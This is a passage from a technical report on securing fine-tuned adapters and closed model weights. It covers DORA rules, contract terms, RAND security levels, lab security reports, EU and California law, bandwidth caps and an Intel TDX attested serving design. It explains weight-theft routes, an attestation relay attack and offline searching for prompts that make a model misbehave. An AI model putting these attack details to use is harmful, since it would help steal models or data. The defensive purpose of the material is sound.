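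Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, a technical standard, sets out the detailed encryption rules. Article 6 requires firms to have an encryption policy based on a risk assessment and the sensitivity of their data. The policy must cover data at rest, data in transit and, "where necessary", data in use. If a firm cannot encrypt data in use, it must process the data in "a separated and protected environment" or take equivalent measures.

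A customer-managed key helps protect data at rest but does not meet the requirement for data in use. A service such as Model Vault comes closest to meeting that requirement. A bank might argue that a dedicated deployment with strict limits on staff access is also a separated and protected environment. That argument is harder to make for a base model that many customers share, because the standard does not specify how much separation is enough.

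The words "where necessary" leave room for judgement. A bank could reasonably decide that an adapter trained on public product brochures needs no protection in use. That decision would be harder to defend for an adapter trained on loan files, or for any model whose prompts contain customers' account details. In either case, the bank should record its reasons.

Article 7 of the standard requires firms to manage keys from creation to destruction and to have a way of replacing lost or compromised keys. The replacement requirement is awkward to meet with OpenAI's system. A customer can rotate its master key as usual, but if it loses that key, it cannot recover existing data by attaching a different one. The bank should therefore keep its own copies of anything it must not lose, such as training data.

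DORA also requires a bank to have a tested exit plan for any service that supports a critical or important function, so that it can move to another provider or bring the work in-house. If the bank cannot download its adapter, it has to plan to rebuild it, with a specific replacement model, stored training data and a realistic estimate of how long retraining and testing would take. Three months might be enough for a tool that drafts emails but not for one that needs approval from the bank's model risk committee.

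Article 30 requires contracts to guarantee that the firm can recover its data in an accessible format if the contract ends or the provider goes out of business. The bank's training files clearly count as its data, but it is less obvious that the adapter does, because the host produced it and the bank may never have had a copy.

For critical or important functions, the contract must also provide a transition period in which the provider continues the service while the bank moves elsewhere. The lender with the retired GPT-4.1 model needed this protection. But retiring one model does not end the contract if the vendor continues to provide others, so the bank should make the contract say that the transition period also applies when a model is retired.

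European supervisors also oversee the most important providers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI. A bank that uses a listed provider must still meet its own duties.

### Contract terms that fill the gaps

A contract can cover much of what a key cannot. The following terms would be useful to any deployer, though only large deployers are likely to get them all.

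| Problem | Term to request |
|---|---|
| The vendor retires the base model | A minimum notice period long enough to retrain and test, and continued access at an agreed price if the replacement is not ready |
| The deployer cannot download the adapter | Export of the adapter or, if the vendor refuses, a full record of the training settings |
| Running models outlast revocation | A maximum time for stopping them and clearing memory, with a right to test this |
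| Host employees can reach plaintext | Access only for listed reasons, with a log that the deployer can see |
| Copies survive outside the customer's key | Deletion of finished adapters, checkpoints, caches and backups by a fixed date, with written confirmation |
| Someone steals the base model | Prompt notice to every customer with an adapter for it |
| The host changes what the key covers | Notice before any reduction in coverage |
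| The host promises not to keep prompts | A right to audit, or attestation reports that the deployer can check itself |

The last problem has occurred in practice. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes evidence of privacy failures at several companies that host models, which the security company Dragos reported in November 2026. Some of the affected requests had specified "zero data retention", a setting under which the host promises not to store them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, then removed 125 model endpoints from its list of endpoints eligible for zero data retention.

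A contract may entitle the deployer to compensation after such a failure, but it cannot make the data secret again. Cohere similarly presents attestation as evidence that customers can use instead of relying on a provider's assurances. For the most sensitive adapters, a deployer should ask for both a contract and attestation, since attestation cannot guarantee notice before a model is retired or help with moving to another one.

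A small deployer that has to accept the vendor's standard terms can still take some precautions on its own. It can keep its training data and test questions outside the host, delete deployments it no longer uses, and check the vendor's retirement schedule every month. It can also train a trial adapter on an open model once a year to learn how long a move would take and how much quality it would lose.

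## How well AI companies guard their own base models

A deployer with an adapter for a closed model relies on the vendor to keep the base weights secret. A bank, for example, can't inspect OpenAI's data centres, so it has to judge the company from press reports, regulatory documents and the company's own publications. Many of these sources refer to the five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

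### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six information security specialists from government. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as exploiting unknown software flaws, bribing employees and tampering with hardware before delivery. RAND included a method if it found a successful real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that are not public.

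RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each security level matches one class, so a company at level 3 can probably stop attackers in the third class and below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
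| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level adds to the protections of the one before it. A company at level 1 has ordinary office security, such as login checks, prompt software updates and basic staff training. At level 2 it also encrypts the weights on disk and on the network, keeps them on servers instead of laptops, and guards the server rooms.

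Level 3 covers threats from people who already have some access. The company keeps the weights in a few central, monitored systems, lets very few employees read them directly and runs a programme to detect insider threats. Everyone else works through copy-resistant interfaces that return the model's output but not the weights file. RAND considers this practical because most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted access to its weights.

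At level 4 the company also encrypts the weights while they are in use, by running the model in trusted execution environments. It isolates the machines that hold the weights, checks its hardware suppliers and screens staff more thoroughly. Level 5 requires technology that still needs development. RAND proposes hardware that computes a model's answers but never releases the weights, as a hardware security module does with keys. It also calls for completely isolated research networks and physical limits on how much data can leave. A private company may be unable to screen staff to this level without government help.

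Customer-managed keys, the subject of most cloud documentation, therefore contribute to level 2. The higher levels depend mainly on who can access the decrypted weights.

The scale is numerical but imprecise. RAND's estimates of which attackers can carry out which attacks are rough averages of expert opinion. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the experts sometimes disagreed strongly.

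RAND's scale may also be out of date, because it measured attackers by people, time and money in 2024, before AI models became good at finding software flaws. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme. If a criminal group can now do with an AI model what used to take a hundred specialists, defences that would have earned level 3 in 2024 may no longer stop that group.

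### The reports of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters said it could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its requests for comment.

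Brianna Rosen, who worked on the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standard and does not name the reviewers.

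Anthropic's objection is reasonable. Levels 2 and 3 differ largely in things an outsider can't see, such as how many employees can read the weights and whether anyone reviews the logs. An assessor without access could miss a strong control, or give credit for one that is documented but not practiced. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether either company is slightly above or below level 3.

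They are better evidence that neither company has reached level 4, because Anthropic has published similar conclusions about itself. Reaching level 4 would change how the companies work. Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models, so a company in a race has a strong reason to put them off.

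### Attackers the companies leave out

According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, has good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it is investing heavily to reach that level.

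Anthropic had narrowed its commitments the year before. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, the set of protections it applies to its more dangerous models, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under the standard.

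Anthropic would presumably still try to stop and investigate a theft by an attacker it leaves out of scope, but it doesn't promise to succeed. The excluded insiders are among the people best placed to copy weights without breaking any encryption.

When Anthropic introduced the third version of its safety policy, it wrote that some later safeguards, such as high robustness against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these recommendations name RAND's level 4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. The recommendations don't describe Anthropic's present security.

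Google and OpenAI are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND levels based on what a model can do, from level 2 for models that could help with serious cyberattacks to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These are also recommendations for the field, and Google doesn't state which level it meets. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes controls such as layered defences and restricted access, but doesn't tie them to a RAND level.

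OpenAI and Anthropic are both visibly trying to improve their security. By July 2025, OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes both companies recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Hiring people who know how states steal secrets is sensible, but the hires are little evidence of how well the weights are protected.

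### A standard for level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to make security level 5, the highest level, achievable. Its roughly 50 participants include decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and security researchers. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the goal is for American AI companies to be able to activate level 5 within three to six months of deciding to.

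The first revision of the SL5 standard, from 2026, concentrates on the facilities, hardware and specialised teams that a company has to prepare years ahead, so that level 5 stays possible by 2028 or 2029. A company can tighten its access rules in a week, but it can't quickly add shielding to a finished building or replace tens of thousands of chips whose origin it never checked. If it waits until a state is clearly trying to steal a particular model, it will probably be too late to build a facility that could protect that model.

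The approach lets companies build a suitable data centre now, keep running it under ordinary rules, and impose the rules that slow down researchers only when a model justifies them. Its weakness is that somebody has to recognise the right moment and accept the delay, possibly while competitors don't.

Some of the standard's requirements approximate capabilities that only governments have today, and its drafters expect that governments may have to get involved. The SL5 Task Force also thinks AI will probably automate much of AI research before any company reaches level 5 on the current path. Deployers therefore cannot yet buy a service with that level of protection, and those that need it should not put their secrets into a hosted model.

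### Limits on outbound data

Large models take a long time to copy, which helps protect them. RAND assumes that leading models fill terabytes of storage and points out that this makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent. A company can slow copying further by capping the rate at which data may leave the network that holds the weights. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it announced preliminary controls of this kind and said it expected to lower the limits over time.

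The time a thief needs to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the permitted transfer rate. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 megabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. The table compares this model with the 87 MB rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-8B discussed earlier.

| Cap on outbound data | 1 TB base model | 87 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|
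| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.7 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 7 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 70 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 minutes |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.9 hours |

A service that sends only text can operate under a tight cap on outgoing bandwidth. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B produced about 22 tokens per second. At roughly four bytes per token, one answer needs about 700 bits per second, and 10,000 simultaneous answers need about 7 megabits per second. Formatting and encryption add to this, and images or video need far more, but the traffic is still small compared with the size of the model.

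A cap on transfer speed lengthens the theft of a base model from hours to days or months, which gives the company a chance to notice it but doesn't stop it if nobody is watching. A thief can also shrink the file first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the copying time at 10 megabits per second from nine days to about two.

The cap has to cover all exits combined, since a thief with ten separate connections could otherwise copy ten times as fast. It also has to run on equipment that the thief can't reconfigure after taking over the servers. It doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so physical searches and locked server rooms matter as much as network rules. A vendor also regularly has to send new models to its own data centres or to a host such as AWS, and exempting those transfers from the cap would make them the obvious target.

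Capping a network's total outbound traffic does almost nothing to protect an adapter. To make stealing an 87 MB file take 30 days, the company would have to limit all outbound data to about 270 bits per second, less than half of what a single answer needs. At any realistic rate, a thief would have the whole adapter before an analyst opened the alert.

Adapters therefore need controls on individual files, such as separate identities and alerts for unusual access, which work regardless of file size. The same controls would help against the Vertex AI attacks.

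### What the law requires in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it.

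The code's safety and security chapter requires each company to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. This resembles RAND's level 3, although the code doesn't name a RAND level or specify how skilled an insider the company has to withstand.

The code then lists measures for weights that the company has not released to the public. The company should:

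- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- encrypt them in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use;
- use confidential computing, meaning attested trusted execution environments, where feasible;
- limit who and what can access them, and harden the software interfaces, for example by limiting the rate of output;
- screen staff who could reach them, and commission independent security reviews.

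A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since stealing it would give an attacker little.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

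SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply. The law helps customers by making the plan public and exposing the company to legal risk if it misdescribes its practices. The company may redact details that would help an attacker.

The two regimes also differ on reporting a theft. Under the EU code, a company must send the Commission's AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. In California, weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The company then normally has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Neither regime requires the company to tell a customer whose adapter depends on the stolen model, so the customer needs that promise in its contract.

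### Judging a vendor from the outside

For a bank deciding whether to trust a vendor with a model fine-tuned on loan files, the best place to start is the vendor's published framework. The bank can use a template from METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, as a checklist. The template has separate headings for security mitigations and for how effective mitigations are. If the framework lists controls without evidence that they work, the bank should ask follow-up questions. It should also compare successive versions of the framework, since a change as important as Anthropic's in May 2025 may appear only in a footnote.

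The bank should then ask which attackers the vendor excludes, whether an outside assessor with internal access has tested the controls, and when. The first answer matters more than the vendor's RAND level. A bank that mainly fears criminals could reasonably accept a vendor at level 3, but a defence contractor could not.

The vendor's answers may apply only to its own base weights. Customers' adapters often sit in ordinary cloud storage under different permissions, and a vendor that protects its base model extremely well may treat them as routine customer data. If another company hosts the model, that company also has a copy of the base weights, and the vendor's security level is not evidence of the host's.

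Access to the model also needs protection, separately from the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access route had stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a key doesn't allow anyone to download weights. But someone with similar access to a bank's fine-tuned model could still extract some of the training data or use the model's answers to imitate it.

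If a state steals the base model, anyone who obtains both that model and an adapter that leaked earlier can use the adapter. An attacker with the base weights can also search offline for prompts that make the model misbehave, then try them on the bank's live service. The bank would have to retest its safeguards.

If the bank moved to an open model, it would no longer depend on secret base weights, but it would have to protect the adapter on its own servers. Few banks, and fewer hospitals, could show that they meet level 3 themselves. A large vendor probably guards files against criminals better than most of them would. The case for leaving is stronger when they fear an attacker that the vendor has declared out of scope.

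## An experiment that runs a private adapter inside protected hardware

RAND's level 4 calls for protecting weights while they are in use. Li, Ma and Yan built a service that does this for a private adapter on a rented cloud machine (*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, 2026). The adapter's owner releases the decryption key only after the machine has proved which software it is running. The bank on Bedrock had no documented way to set this condition.

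Suppose a small company has trained an adapter that extracts the main facts from loan applications, and a bank wants to use it. The company doesn't want to hand over its adapter, the bank doesn't want to show the company its customers' files, and neither trusts the cloud provider with anything. The base model is public. (A separate proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest, deals with releasing a vendor's secret base weights.)

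The service uses Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. The provider still controls the host's operating system, the storage and the network, and Li and colleagues assume it may alter files, replay old messages or redirect traffic.

### How the two parties release their secrets

1. The company and the bank each open their own connection to the service using TLS, the protocol that also secures websites. The service keeps its private TLS key in the trust domain's memory.
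2. Each party sends a fresh random challenge of 32 bytes, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation report.
3. The service hashes the challenge together with its public TLS key, a session identifier, the caller's role and a fingerprint of the machine's boot log, among other things. It then obtains a quote, Intel's term for a signed attestation report, that contains this hash.
4. Each party checks the quote for itself. The signature must be genuine, the machine must have Intel's current security updates, the software must be the version the party approved, and the hash must match both the challenge and the connection in use.
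5. A party that is satisfied signs its approval. The company then sends the 256-bit key to its adapter.
6. The service decrypts the adapter in memory, checks its structure and loads it with the base model.
7. The bank sends its prompt and receives the answer over its own connection.

The company never sees the prompts or answers, and the bank never receives the adapter or its key. The provider stores the adapter only as ciphertext. It can't substitute one encrypted adapter for another, because decryption fails unless the adapter's identifier and fingerprint match those the owner used when encrypting it.

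Some earlier systems put an intermediary between the parties, such as SeSeMI's key service, which applies the policies of both users and model owners. Li and colleagues use no intermediary, so neither party relies on anyone else's check. Both parties still have to review and approve the same software in advance.

### Tying the quote to the connection

If the quote contained only the company's challenge, the provider could steal the decryption key. It could redirect the company's connection to an ordinary server under its control. That server can't produce a valid quote, but it could pass the challenge to the genuine service and return the genuine quote. Every check would pass, and the company would send its key to the provider's server. The server could then forward the key to the genuine service, which would work normally, so nobody would notice the theft. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026)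 call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*.

Adding the TLS key to the hash defeats the relay. The genuine quote then contains a hash of the genuine service's public key, but the company's connection uses the key of the provider's server. The keys don't match, so the company sends nothing. The provider's server can't present the genuine public key instead, because opening a TLS connection requires a signature made with the matching private key, which is inside the trust domain. *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) described this method for an older Intel TEE.

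The defence works only while the private key stays secret. A service may use the same key for many connections. An attacker who obtained it could run the relay from any machine, because the public keys would match and the genuine service would supply a fresh quote for each challenge. The key might leak through a software bug, or an attacker might guess it if the machine generates poor random numbers.

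*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September 2026 working draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, reports that several products were open to relays of this kind. The products generated the quote while the connection was being set up and tied it to a challenge and the server's public key. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is set up and including a secret that only its two ends share. Li and colleagues' hash contains a session identifier but no such secret, so their service is probably open to the same attack if its TLS key leaks.

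Gu and colleagues offer another remedy, TLSLatch, which ties the quote to the one-time key the server creates for each connection. A gate on the client's computer holds back outgoing data until the check passes. An attacker with the long-lived key would still have to create a new one-time key outside the trust domain, and no valid quote would cover it.

### Loading the bytes that were checked

The provider also controls the disks, so even public files are at risk of tampering. A typical program checks a file's hash against the expected value, then gives the file's location to a software library, which opens the file again. The provider could replace the file after the check but before the library opens it. Altered base weights could lead to wrong answers for the bank, as could an altered tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model works on.

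Li and colleagues' service reads each file into protected memory, checks that copy and passes the same bytes to OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models. It doesn't read the file from disk again, so replacing the file later has no effect. The decrypted adapter exists only in memory. The service turns off swap files and crash dumps because they could write parts of that memory to storage.

Even a correct adapter has no effect if the software sets its scaling factor, α/r, to zero. The adapter loads without an error, but the model answers as if it were not there. Li and colleagues tested this on the 4B and 8B models with two prompts each. The adapter changed the answers at the normal factor of 2, but at zero the answers matched those of the model without an adapter.

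They also tried to load four faulty packages for each model, with a wrong identifier, fingerprint, key or size. The service refused all of them.

### A routine update that blocked the key

The most informative refusal was unplanned. Before one of the 8B tests, an automatic update on the virtual machine changed three entries in the log of GRUB, the program that starts the operating system. Intel's status check still rated the machine as fully up to date, but the verifier found that the log differed from the approved version and withheld the adapter's key.

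The update was apparently harmless, but the verifier was right to refuse. Someone who can change how a machine starts may be able to run different software on it, and a hash doesn't show whether a change is routine or malicious. Intel's status only indicates whether the platform has current security fixes. A company that checked the status alone would have released its key to a machine whose startup process it had never approved.

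This strictness means that the company and the bank must both review every new version of the boot program, operating system or service and update their lists of approved fingerprints. If either is late, the service stops. Postponing updates doesn't avoid the problem, because both parties also reject machines without Intel's latest fixes.

The cloud provider's maintenance can also restart the machine, and the company then has to check a new quote and send the key again. The company therefore needs to keep its own verifier running at all hours, much as an AWS customer with an external key store has to keep its key manager online. With the 8B model, the service took 158 to 182 seconds to become ready after a reboot.

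### Identical answers and a quarter of a second

Li and colleagues rented virtual machines from Google Cloud in Singapore and tested three base models, each with rank-16 adapters. For every prompt, they compared the complete service's answer with the answer the same model gave when called directly inside the same trust domain. Each model handled 400 turns of hotel and restaurant booking dialogue, 100 conversations to summarise and 32 council agenda items to turn into minutes.

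All 532 pairs of answers were identical for every model. This is expected, because both versions do the same arithmetic on the same processor and always pick the most likely next token. The match is good evidence that encrypting and loading the adapter doesn't damage it, but it isn't evidence of accuracy or security. The 8B model recorded the booking details exactly right in 66.5% of turns, with or without the service.

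| Measurement on the 32 GB machine | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average request through the service | 1.82 s | 6.84 s | 11.07 s |
| Same model called directly | 1.59 s | 6.57 s | 10.80 s |
| Added time | 0.23 s | 0.27 s | 0.26 s |
| From receiving the key to being ready | 9.4 s | 19.2 s | 29.0 s |
| Memory in use | 6.9 GiB | 21.6 GiB | 29.3 GiB |

The added time hardly depends on the model's size because nearly all of it comes from work outside the model, in handling the request and sending it over the network. It lengthens a typical request by 14% with the smallest model but by under 3% with the 8B model.

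These figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself, since both versions ran inside it. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Confidential LLM Inference*, using Llama 2 models on Intel server processors. TDX added 5.5% to 10.7% overhead compared with running directly on the same hardware, part of which came from using a virtual machine. If similar percentages apply to Li and colleagues' 8B model, TDX accounts for roughly 0.6 to 1 second of the 10.8 seconds, more than the attested service adds.

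### The confidential GPU run

Eleven seconds per request is acceptable for drafting meeting minutes in the background, but slow for a conversation. Li and colleagues therefore also timed the 8B model with its adapter on an Nvidia H20 GPU in Beijing, with confidential computing mode switched on. The average answer to a booking prompt took 0.41 seconds on the GPU and 15.1 seconds on the protected CPU in Singapore, more than 36 times as long.

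Both runs used llama.cpp, a different program from the one in the main experiment, and their prompts differed from those used to measure the 11-second average. The timings exclude loading the model and sending data over the network.

The GPU result shows that confidential hardware can run a model of this size with an adapter fast enough for live use. Before the test, the researchers checked a fresh attestation report from the GPU. But they did not repeat the two-party release on the GPU machine, in which the adapter owner and the client each check the machine before sending it a secret. A complete version would have to attest the virtual machine and the GPU together, because the adapter and the prompts pass through the virtual machine's memory on their way to the GPU.

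Li and colleagues did not run the H20 with confidential mode switched off, so the result also can't be used to estimate that mode's overhead. The 36-fold gap mostly reflects the difference between a data centre GPU and a small virtual machine with eight virtual processors, which would be slow without TDX too, so it doesn't measure the overhead of protecting a CPU either. On processors with at least 32 cores, Chrapek and colleagues ran a 7B model inside TDX at well below 200 milliseconds per token, a threshold that is roughly human reading speed. Li and colleagues' 8B model needed about 500 milliseconds per token.

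A CPU can also be cheaper. At the cloud prices Chrapek and colleagues used, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX CPU when there were few simultaneous requests. The CPU's advantage disappeared at around 128 simultaneous requests with short prompts, and at far fewer with long ones. A specialist adapter that a few clients use occasionally may therefore not justify a GPU.

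### What confidential mode costs on a GPU

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measures the performance of two language models on one Google Cloud machine type with confidential mode on and off. With the mode on, total output fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and users waited 22% and 28% longer, respectively, for the first token. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 with the mode off. Wang and colleagues suggest initially reserving 15% to 25% more capacity, then testing with real traffic.

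Other measurements range from almost nothing to more than a third.

| Source | Protected hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor with TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | 15–17.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Nvidia B200 | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

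Much of the range probably comes from software. The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed in confidential mode, but every instruction from the CPU crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid, of the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, found that sending one instruction took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. Their test program sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation. When it sent them one at a time, a step took 2.4 times as long as in ordinary mode. When it recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single unit, which Nvidia calls a CUDA graph, the step was 4% slower.

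The authors' employer benefits from low figures, but the explanation fits the other evidence. Chrapek and colleagues also found that the penalty shrinks as the GPU handles more requests at once, because each instruction then does more work. A deployer that measures a 35% loss should check its serving software before concluding that confidential computing is too expensive.

According to Chrapek and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its own memory, unlike Intel's server processors. Nvidia added memory encryption in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200.

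### LoRATEE and other split designs

A deployer could instead protect only the adapter. LoRATEE, a system from 2025 that Li and colleagues compare with their own, keeps customers' adapters inside a TEE and has an ordinary GPU do the base model's heavy matrix calculations. LoRA makes this division easy because the two parts of each result can be computed separately and then added:

output = Wh + (α/r)B(Ah)

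Here h is the layer's input, a list of numbers. The GPU computes Wh with the public base weights, and the TEE computes the rest. With the rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-8B discussed earlier, the TEE would do less than 1% of the multiplications. Customers can still share one copy of the base model on the GPU.

The drawback is the traffic between the GPU and the TEE. That same adapter affects 252 matrix calculations per token, and the GPU repeatedly has to wait for the TEE's part of a result. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a related design for personal devices, describes this delay as excessive and protects only the most sensitive adapters. A split can still be faster than running everything in a TEE on the CPU. *SecureInfer* (2025), which also keeps adapters in a TEE, reports a speedup of up to 4.7 times.

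Splitting the work also makes it harder to protect the client's prompt. The base weights are public, but h depends on the prompt, and the host can read anything in an ordinary GPU's memory. One defence is for the TEE to add random noise m to h, receive W(h + m) from the GPU and subtract Wm, which it calculated beforehand. Preparing new noise for every calculation takes a lot of computation, so some designs reuse it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports that this reuse can expose the protected weights.

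In the loan example, the bank's files are at least as sensitive as the company's adapter. Li and colleagues' design fits better because it keeps the prompt, the adapter and the whole calculation inside one trust domain. LoRATEE makes more sense when the adapter is the main secret and many customers need fast answers.

### One adapter per machine

Li and colleagues allow only one base model and one private adapter in each trust domain. This makes it clear whose secrets the machine holds, but loses much of the memory saving that adapters normally offer. A hundred 8B services at 29.3 GiB each would need about 2,900 GiB of memory, most of it for a hundred copies of the same base model and the software that runs it. To share a machine safely, the service would need separate keys for each adapter owner and would have to keep each client's cached conversation data apart.

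The company has less control once it has sent the key. It can refuse to release the key after the next restart, but Li and colleagues describe no way for an owner to remove an adapter the service has already loaded. Since the company has to approve the software, it could require a version that erases the adapter after a fixed period unless the company renews its permission. The provider couldn't easily replace that version with one that has no deadline, because the changed software would fail the next attestation check.

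The protection also depends on the hardware. Attestation doesn't prevent side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing and memory use. It also doesn't show who can physically reach the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes to close this gap with certificates from the organisation that runs the machine.

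## A proposed standard for releasing a vendor's weights to a customer's machines

Li and colleagues used a public base model, so they had to protect only the adapter and the prompts. A vendor that installs a closed model on a customer's own infrastructure, such as a sovereign cloud that stays within one country's borders, must also protect the base weights. Kerner notes that OpenAI and Anthropic recently faced public disputes over what customer data their systems accessed and retained, which gives other customers a reason to insist on such an installation. The Mistral leak showed that a contract forbidding customers from copying the weights can't prevent them from doing so.

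In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed standard for releasing a vendor's weights to a customer's machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer". WCM keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the vendor has signed.

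The model still has to run on plaintext weights, so WCM relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the customer's premises. Somebody has to check that TEE first, and Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) points out that moving a model onto customer-owned infrastructure changes who must check it. Here the deployer is also the host, so the vendor needs proof about the deployer's machine.

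### The manifest and its two signatures

Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The "builder" is the company that made the model, usually the vendor. The "custodian" runs the key broker, the service that releases the decryption key. Both sign the manifest.

| Part of the manifest | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Identity of the weights | Ties the conditions to one particular model |
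| Accepted measurements | Lists the fingerprints of serving software that may receive the key |
| Required hardware evidence | States which attestation the machine must supply, from the processor alone or from the GPU as well |
| Builder's signature | Confirms that the model's maker approved these conditions |
| Custodian's signature | Confirms that the broker's operator agreed to them |

The manifest can also link to an OpenSSF Model Signing signature, which identifies who published the files but doesn't determine whether a given machine is currently allowed to decrypt them.

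A broker must be able to supply the decryption key, so a customer that ran its own ordinary broker could decrypt the weights without any TEE. The custodian can instead be the vendor or a third company that both trust. A customer whose site has no internet connection would need an on-premises broker that is run by someone the vendor trusts or runs inside its own TEE.

### What the key broker decides

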